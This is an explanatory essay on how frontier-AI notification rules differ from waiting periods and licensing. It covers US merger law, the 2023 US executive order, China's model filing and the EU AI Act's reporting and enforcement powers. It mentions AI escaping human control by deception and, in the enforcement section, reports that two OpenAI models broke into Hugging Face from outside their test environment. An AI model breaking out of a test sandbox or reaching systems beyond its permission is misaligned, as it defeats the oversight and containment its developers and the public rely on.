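# Why frontier AI developers must notify regulators but need not wait for an answer

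## What separates a duty to notify from a duty to wait?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train such models on very large computer clusters and release them as an online service or as files that anyone can download. Governments want to know about these models early because abilities that help a chemist or a programmer may also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A 2023 US executive order, the EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois all created notification duties, which require developers to tell a public authority about a model or a training run but not to get its consent. None of them created a waiting period, a fixed time after notice during which the developer may not release the model.

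A deadline for notifying a regulator is different from a waiting period. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline requires the developer to hold anything back while the state considers the report. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models comes a little closer to requiring a wait, since it recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release. That may well delay a launch, but the code gives no public authority a right to object during those days.

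### From publication to licensing

The lightest kind of rule is a duty to publish. California, for example, requires large developers to post a document on their websites describing how they assess catastrophic risks, but no official has to read it before a model is released. Under a notification duty, the developer must send information to a named authority, often in confidence, but still chooses the release date. An objection window adds a waiting period, after which the developer may release the model if the regulator has not objected. Licensing is stricter still, because the developer may not release the model until the regulator approves it, as with new medicines in the United States.

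The gap between an objection window and licensing is easy to underrate, because a careful regulator with enough staff might reach the same decisions under either. The difference appears when the regulator is slow or short of people. An objection window then lets every model through, and licensing holds every model back. (A waiting period could also exist with no power to object at all. A law might simply give officials thirty days to warn banks and hospitals about a model that is good at finding software flaws.)

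No notification duty enacted for frontier models in the United States or the European Union includes a waiting period. This claim does not cover bills before Congress or the nominally voluntary scheme under which US officials have reviewed some models before release since June 2026. It also does not cover products regulated for other reasons. A medical device containing AI, for example, may need approval before sale because it is a medical device.

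### The five parts of an objection window

Anyone drafting an objection window has to settle five things:

1. **The trigger:** which event, or what size of model or transaction, brings the duty into play.
2. **The clock:** when the time starts, how long it lasts, and what can extend it.
3. **The standard for objecting:** what the regulator must believe or prove in order to stop the release.
4. **The default rule:** what happens if the regulator has not acted when the time runs out.
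5. **The route of appeal:** who can overturn an objection, and who has to go to court.

US merger law has answered all five questions since 1976, when Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. A merger is hard to undo once two companies have combined their staff, factories and accounts, so the Act requires them to give notice and wait before they combine. The parallel with AI is fairly clear for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

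The duty to notify depends mostly on money. The text of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, sets thresholds that rise each year with the size of the economy. WilmerHale's *2026 HSR Threshold* (2026) gives the lowest as $133.9 million from February 17, 2026. Between that figure and a higher one (originally $200 million), the duty applies only if the companies are big enough, which broadly means that one has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million. Above the higher figure, the value of the deal is enough. Some purchases are exempt at any price, such as goods bought in the ordinary course of business. None of these tests requires anyone to decide whether the deal is harmful, so they cover a great many harmless mergers, which the review then has to separate from the harmful ones.

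The waiting period starts when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice have received the completed forms, normally from both companies. It lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders for their shares. The agencies can end it early. They can also extend it by issuing a second request, which demands further documents and data. The wait then continues for up to 30 days after the companies have supplied the material. Any further extension requires a court's permission, although the FTC notes that the companies and the government may agree on more time.

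Suppose two companies file on March 2, 2026. If the agencies do nothing, the wait ends on April 1. If one of the agencies sends a second request on March 30 and the companies deliver the last of the documents on July 31, the second wait runs to Monday, August 31, because the 30th day is a Sunday. The "30-day" wait has become six months, and much of the added time depended on how quickly the companies could answer. According to the FTC's *How Mergers are Reviewed*, the "vast majority" of reviewed deals may proceed after the first look, without a second request.

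The agencies take their standard from section 7 of the Clayton Act, an older provision of the same *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It forbids an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" means the government does not have to show that prices will certainly rise. But it must make a case about competition, and it cannot object under this section on the grounds that it dislikes the buyer or worries about jobs.

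By default, the companies can close the deal when the waiting period ends, unless a court has intervened. But under the Act, the agencies can still sue later, even if they did not act during that period. An AI law could copy this feature, and a regulator might then be less tempted to object merely to protect itself against a mistake.

The Act puts most of the burden of appeal on the government. The agencies cannot keep a deal on hold indefinitely by refusing to answer. To block it, they have to ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that freezes the deal while the case proceeds, before the companies are free to close. Under a licensing rule, the rejected applicant would have to sue instead. As a smaller safeguard, a company that finds a second request unduly burdensome can petition a senior official within the agency who has no direct responsibility for the enforcement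 recommendation in its case.

Such a law is easier to apply to mergers than to AI models in one respect, because a merger closes once, on a date the parties can name. A developer may revise a model many times after its first release, and somebody has to decide which revisions start a new waiting period.

### Training compute as a trigger

Most laws on frontier models begin with training compute, a number that has no counterpart in merger law. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

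A rule of thumb gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, from which it learns. The 6 comes from counting the work per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, or four. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

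Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. The 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10^26, and so does California's law, as Kodama and Chen record. Meta's model used nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. With the same number of parameters, it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

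Legislators like to measure training compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from plans it has to make anyway, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. A single number is also hard to argue about. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and it is very expensive, so a high threshold covers a few rich companies and leaves out universities and small firms.

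Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for the danger that legislators care about. Better training methods let a later model match an earlier one with less compute, so a fixed threshold can exclude models as dangerous as those it once covered. Training compute also leaves out the computing a finished model does while answering, which can make it much more capable. These faults seem tolerable in a notification duty, where wrongly including a model only creates some paperwork. They would matter more in a waiting period, which would delay harmless models above the threshold while letting dangerous ones below it go ahead.

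### China's filing rule

China's government does hold models back, although on paper its rule resembles a notification duty. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which covers most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The article does not mention approval, and the older filing procedure it borrows allowed providers to file up to ten working days after a service had started.

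In practice, Chinese regulators have gone further than the written rules. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes a second and much harder filing for large models. The company gives officials test accounts before launch and may have to adjust the model several times until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is satisfied. Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on details, including who starts the process. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms merely had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan thought that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied.

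Later evidence favors Sheehan. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analyzed more than 6,000 registry records running to November 2025 and found that public-facing models must go through filing before launch, and that the review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services that had completed national filing by the end of 2025. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, warn that the regulator may take down unfiled services and that app stores must check compliance before listing a product. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, describes an enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 and whose targets include failure to file. Three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese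 AI rules, still list both the security assessment and the filing or registration as compulsory.

For the first public launch of a new model, China's filing rule amounts to approval before launch, even though the Interim Measures do not call it that. It is closer to licensing than to an objection window, since a company that hears nothing cannot safely go ahead. But it is a poor template for a frontier-safety law. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests focus on content, especially what a chatbot will say about forbidden subjects. The rule does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and it largely misses new versions. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share a single registry entry, even though R1's release in January 2025 set off a rush among Chinese companies to deploy it.

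## What did the 2023 US executive order make developers report?

The first US notification duty for frontier models gave officials no comparable power over a launch. President Joe Biden created it on October 30, 2023, in section 4.2 of an order on AI. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing very capable models or showed an intent to do so, and from anyone who owned, built or acquired a very large computing cluster.

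### Which models and clusters counted

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception.

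Section 4.2 also set thresholds in numbers, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

- more than 10^26 operations of training compute for a model in general;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the strings of letters that represent DNA;
- for a cluster, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, with links between machines faster than 100 gigabits per second.

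According to *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, OpenAI's GPT-3 had used about 318 times less compute than the general threshold, and a reportable cluster would contain around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At its theoretical peak, such a cluster would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to carry out 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak, which is more realistic for training, it would need about a month.

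Officials set the general threshold to exclude the models of 2023 but cover the next generation, according to an account of a White House briefing cited by Morrison Foerster. Ten months later, the Commerce Department still thought the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

### What went into a report

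A developer above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the developer guarded them. Finally, it had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and what the developer had done in response. Owners of large computing clusters had to report only that the clusters existed, where they were and how much computing power they had.

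The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to give. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report results but did not have the government run the tests, though critics sometimes described a heavier duty. In testimony published in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House subcommittee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming".

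The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said companies would have to tell the government about models trained with large amounts of computing power and share information about safety testing. The department later confirmed that it had collected answers, but it did not name the companies or describe their disclosures. The public therefore has no record of whether any filing revealed a dangerous model.

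### The quarterly timetable

The order left open how regular reporting would work, and experts raised the point at once, as Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, noted. The answer came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls. It released a proposed rule on September 9, 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). The full text appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024), and it set out these steps:

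1. A company checks whether it is conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or plans to do either within six months.
2. If so, it emails the bureau by the next quarterly date: April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15. The notice covers plans for the following six months.
3. The bureau sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
4. If a notice or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If the bureau wants something clarified, the company has seven days, though it may request more.
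5. A company with nothing further to report confirms this each quarter, and may stop after seven such quarters in a row.

The bureau also raised the reporting threshold for the speed of a cluster's links to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. A large enough training run now required notice without any judgment about dangerous abilities. The bureau expected the new survey to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Across 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

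Suppose a company that has never reported before decides on April 20 to begin a very large training run on June 1. Its first notice is due on July 15, six weeks after training starts. If the bureau sends questions on July 25, the company must answer by August 24. It may train throughout this period, and may release the model if it finishes before then.

All these deadlines applied to the company. The bureau had no deadline for sending its questions, reading the answers or reaching a view. In merger review the government does face a deadline, but none was necessary here because companies did not have to wait for the bureau's reply. Releasing a model did not itself trigger a notice.

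### A power to ask questions

The order's legal basis helps explain why developers did not have to wait for an answer. As Morrison Foerster explains, a president can impose duties on private companies only with power granted by the Constitution or a statute. For the duties on developers and cluster owners, section 4.2 cited only the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry toward the needs of national defense. The order did not specify which part of the Act it relied on, but the proposed rule cited section 705.

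That section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. These are powers to gather information, and nothing in the section lets the president forbid a company to train, sell or publish a model.

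The penalties also enforce only the duty to report. Anyone who willfully fails to file a required report risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The president can also ask a court to stop a violation of the Act. But releasing a model did not violate the Act, so a court could probably have done little more than order a company to file a missing report.

The department could have tried to impose a wait indirectly by demanding test results thirty days before any release, but it would have had to argue that delaying a product was necessary or appropriate for gathering information. That argument seems weak, since officials could get the same test results after release.

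A notice could have led first to more questions, backed by the government's power to inspect and to take testimony. Under the proposed rule, officials would use the answers to judge which models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and whether to encourage the development of particular kinds. If a test revealed a dangerous ability, they might invest in defenses against it or check that the company had adequate protection against theft and misuse.

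Officials could also have asked the company to delay. It might well have agreed, but refusing would not have broken any rule in section 4.2, and officials would have needed a different law to order it to stop. They also could not easily have pressured the company by publishing the test results. If a company requests confidentiality, section 705 forbids disclosure unless the president determines that secrecy is against the interest of the national defense.

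### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Opponents thought that even the reporting went too far, mainly because of the Act's purpose. The Utah Attorney General, on behalf of a group of twenty state attorneys general, argued that the Act lets the president order the production of materials for military defense, but not supervise a new technology. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, made a similar case. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, developed the point in his written testimony to the House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). He accepted that section 705 was the most relevant provision, but noted that the government mostly used it to find out where it should pay to expand production. Section 4.2, he argued, would expand nothing and might discourage companies from building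 large models.

In the proposed rule, the Commerce Department began its reply with the words about industry studies. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI, and that the armed forces would come to depend on the most capable models. The government therefore needed to know who was building these models and whether they were reliable and safe from tampering. It also needed to prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

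This reply is convincing for some of the reports and weaker for others. A count of large clusters and their owners looks much like an ordinary industrial survey, as do questions about security at companies whose products the military may buy. A test of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen looks less like a study of industrial capacity, even if the result might influence defense spending. The quarterly schedule also had no end date for a company that kept training large models, so "study" is a slightly odd word for it. Still, section 705 is broad and does not require each question to increase production.

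A second objection was that the Act is for emergencies. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quotes Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota as saying "There's not a national emergency" on AI. The administration answered that the threat to national security justified using the Act. The objection is weak as a reading of the statute, because section 705 does not mention an emergency. Even the Act's stronger power, to make companies put defense contracts first, does not require a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would add that requirement to the stronger power.

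Opponents also complained that Biden had gone around Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told the subcommittee that Biden had used the Act because Congress had not legislated. That explains the choice politically but doesn't answer the legal objection, since inaction by Congress can't broaden an old statute. An article in Lawfare likewise argued that this part of the Act was intended to play a marginal role, and that using it to govern frontier models went against that intent.

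The two sides disagreed less about making developers wait for approval than the quarrel suggests. Neither the order nor the proposed rule required anyone to get permission, although the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, accused the order of "gatekeeping". Supporters of stronger oversight did not think the Act was enough. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranked it among the more promising existing laws, but concluded that a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

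### Revocation

No court settled the argument. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The Commerce Department had closed public comments on its proposed rule the previous October but never issued a final version. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalized. No company ever had to file a quarterly notice under it, and the only compulsory reporting came through the January 2024 survey.

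Revoking the order did not repeal section 705. Congress had set most of the Act's powers to expire on September 30, 2026, although Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows the administration still directing money under the Act that October. Under section 705's wording, the power to demand information continues for two years after the Act expires. A president could probably use it to send AI developers another survey, but would face the same dispute over what the survey may ask.

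## What must AI providers tell the European Commission, and when?

The European Union's notification duty has outlasted the American one, partly because it rests on a statute rather than a president's order. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, applies the duty to "providers", roughly meaning companies that develop a model and place it on the market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, wherever the company is based. Providers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

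### Which models count

Some of the Act's duties apply to every general-purpose model, which the Commission usually takes to mean one trained with at least 10^23 FLOP of compute. These duties, in Articles 53 and 54, mostly concern documents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation to give the AI Office on request, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it releases the model.

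The duty to notify applies only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes it out of date, but the official text of July 27, 2026 still had the original figure.

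The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include in the count both the main training run and the computing used to generate private training data, even data the provider later discards, but exclude computing used for testing. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

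Suppose a provider trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the threshold. But suppose the provider selected some of that text from 12 trillion tokens written by its own 200-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter per token needed for prediction. That adds

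2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is about 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider has to notify.

### The two-week notice

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

The European Commission's guidelines leave a provider little room to delay the notice by claiming that it does not know yet whether it must notify. A provider should estimate the total training compute before a large training run starts, and notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, including any further training after release. The two weeks for notifying can therefore begin before there is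 a model to test.

The notice can be very short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. For a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the main entry would be "3.8 × 10^25 FLOP". The guidelines do not call for a release date or for safety test results, which the 2023 US order required. Officials therefore learn that a company is training a large model, but very little about what the model may be able to do.

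One notice can also cover many releases. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first, general stage of training) as a single model, so a company that releases five improved versions from one run notifies once. This reduces paperwork, but if legislators ever attached a waiting period to the notice, it would cover the first version and miss the later ones, some of which might be far more capable. China's registry has the same gap.

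Another company that modifies the model can also become a provider. The European Commission says this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

### Disputes over classification

A provider whose model crosses the threshold may submit arguments with its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider. It can use actual or forecast benchmark scores to try to show that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission's view is that a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk and the provider must keep managing it.

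Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for deciding, and sending arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If it rejects them or never replies, the duties continue. The provider may release the model without waiting for an answer, because the answer determines only which duties apply.

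The Commission can also designate a model without receiving a notice. If a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In the second case, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

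The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Listed models are subject to the extra duties. Listing does not mean that the Commission has approved a model, and a provider does not have to wait for it before releasing one.

### When the safety reports are due

Article 55 sets out the extra duties. A provider must test its model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details and most of the dates. A provider that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

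The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is built around two documents. The Framework describes how a company manages risk across its models and how much risk it will accept. The Model Report covers a particular model and contains the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable.

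| What the company does | When |
|---|---|
| Confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of the Article 52 notice, and at least two weeks before release |
| Gives the AI Office the Framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Completes a full risk assessment | Before release |
| Gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
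| Gives the AI Office an updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirming the update |
| Makes a first report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm |

The company confirms its own Framework, without an official's signature. If it leaves everything to the last permitted day, the AI Office receives the document about a week before release, and the code gives the office no right to object during that week.

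A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send its full Model Report up to 15 business days after releasing a model. It must first send an interim report, without delay, containing its case that the risks are acceptable and any new information that changes the wider picture of risk. The regulator may therefore receive the detailed test results three weeks after the public has started using the model. According to Samwald and colleagues, this allowance is meant to make it easier to place models on the market.

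Similar rules apply to later versions of a model. A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the model's earlier safety case must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The company has five business days after confirming the updated report to send it to the AI Office, so it can still release the change before the office receives the report.

The code requires a company to hold back only if the company itself finds the risks unacceptable, in which case it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The company must state in its Framework whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to go ahead, but the code does not require them to have any.

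### An example with dates

Suppose a provider that has signed the code decides on Monday, January 11, 2027 to train a model with 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. It plans to start training on February 1 and release the model in late July. The steps are as follows:

1. **January 25:** The two weeks run out, and the provider sends its notice.
2. **February 1:** Training starts. The provider does not need a reply first.
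3. **February 22:** Four weeks have passed since the notice, so the provider must have confirmed its Framework.
4. **March 1:** This is the last day for giving the Framework to the AI Office.
5. **May to July:** The provider finishes training, tests the model and decides that the risks are acceptable.
6. **July 26:** The provider releases the model and sends its Model Report, or an interim one.
7. **August 16:** If the AI Office has accepted a delay, the full report is due.

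By the release date the Commission has known about the model for six months. It may have asked questions in that time, and a sensible provider would probably have answered them. But the release is lawful even if the Commission has done nothing since January, or if the provider argued then that its model poses no systemic risk and is still waiting for a decision.

A notice could even arrive after release. A provider might learn on July 20 that extra training has pushed a smaller model, also due out on July 26, over the threshold. The two-week limit would then run until August 3, although "without delay" would usually require the provider to notify the Commission sooner.

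Article 52 therefore has a trigger, as an objection window would, and a deadline that binds only the provider. It does not require the provider to hold the model back for any period, so it needs no default rule for what happens if the Commission does not respond.

### What the Commission can do with a notice

A notice makes it easier for the Commission to use its other powers, because officials then know where to look. The mildest of these powers, in *Article 91*, lets the Commission demand documents and information by a set date. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*, which also allows evaluations to investigate a systemic risk. Before either kind of evaluation, the office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives.

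The procedural rules for these evaluations came only in July 2026, less than two weeks before the powers took effect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the model's weights and the same access the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal how they are testing the model.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that officials can test a model before its release. This reading seems reasonable, because Article 92 does not mention timing and the guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the pre-training run. But Article 92 does not forbid a provider to release a model while officials are still testing it.

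The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the stronger powers. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern. The wording attaches no such condition to a withdrawal or recall, which is odd, since these are the harsher measures. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding.

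A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a Commission request risks a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to providers that break the Act's other rules for general-purpose models, give false information or refuse access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

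The European Commission also has a power that comes close to a ban on release. The July regulation lets it order interim measures in urgent cases, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. Releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards might well count as a breach, because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks.

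This is an emergency order, which stops a particular model because of an urgent danger and leaves every other provider free to release. The Commission has to justify and issue the order before the release date. In the example above, it could in principle have done so on July 25. A provider might challenge the order in court, and it would have at least one serious argument. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act, which mention detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings but not a power to keep models off the market in the meantime.

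### The first months of enforcement

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that amended the AI Act in 2026, did not change the notification system. The Commission's online edition marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51, 52, 91 to 93 or 101. The main changes were to other rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

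The enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, from outside their test environment. 高 recounts that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. An Article 52 notice would not have helped much, since it reports only how much computing a model uses. The incident rule is more relevant because it gives companies that have signed the code five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

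The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found supervision very cooperative until then. In the requests, the office assumed that providers had already checked whether their models posed systemic risk and had prepared their documents. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their Article 55 duties. The office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

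On September 11, after further questions about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a report for a German AI news site, that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, so outsiders could not easily tell which a recall would affect.

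## Why does the EU check general-purpose models after release and not before?

The EU put its rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, a product-safety law, and officials rarely approve products before sale under such laws. Makers check most products themselves, and the authorities step in later if something is wrong. When the EU institutions negotiated the Act, they mainly argued about whether developers of these models should have binding duties at all. None of their formal positions would have made a developer wait for an official's answer.

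### How EU product law works

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as part of the New Legislative Framework, a set of general rules for selling products in the EU. Under these rules, the maker checks that a product meets the legal requirements, a step called "conformity assessment". It then attaches the CE marking, the letters found on most electrical goods in Europe, and may sell the product throughout the EU. For some riskier products, the maker must first get a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organization designated by a national government. Market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale and can order them off the market.

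The AI Act applies this system to "high-risk" AI, a class defined mostly by what the AI is for. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who checks it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own product. A company that sells biometric software, such as facial recognition software, may do the same only if it has fully applied the EU's technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body. For products that already have an assessment procedure, such as medical devices, the AI requirements become part of that procedure.

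The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explain why the Act relies so heavily on self-assessment. They limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because of the "current experience of professional pre-market certifiers" and the different nature of the risks. This seems to mean that the certifiers knew about machines and toys but were not ready for AI.

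EU law allows officials to check some AI systems before sale. When a biometric system intended for police or immigration authorities needs outside assessment, a public authority does it instead of a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also made the AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, although notified bodies will do the testing. In both cases the company may not sell the system until it passes, which is closer to licensing than to an objection window. But these checks apply to systems with a particular use, and the company can release the underlying model without such a check.

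### Why a general-purpose model fits badly

The Act's original design sorts AI by purpose. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives spam filters as an example of minimal risk and customer-support chatbots as one of moderate risk. High-risk uses need a conformity assessment, and the Act bans a few uses.

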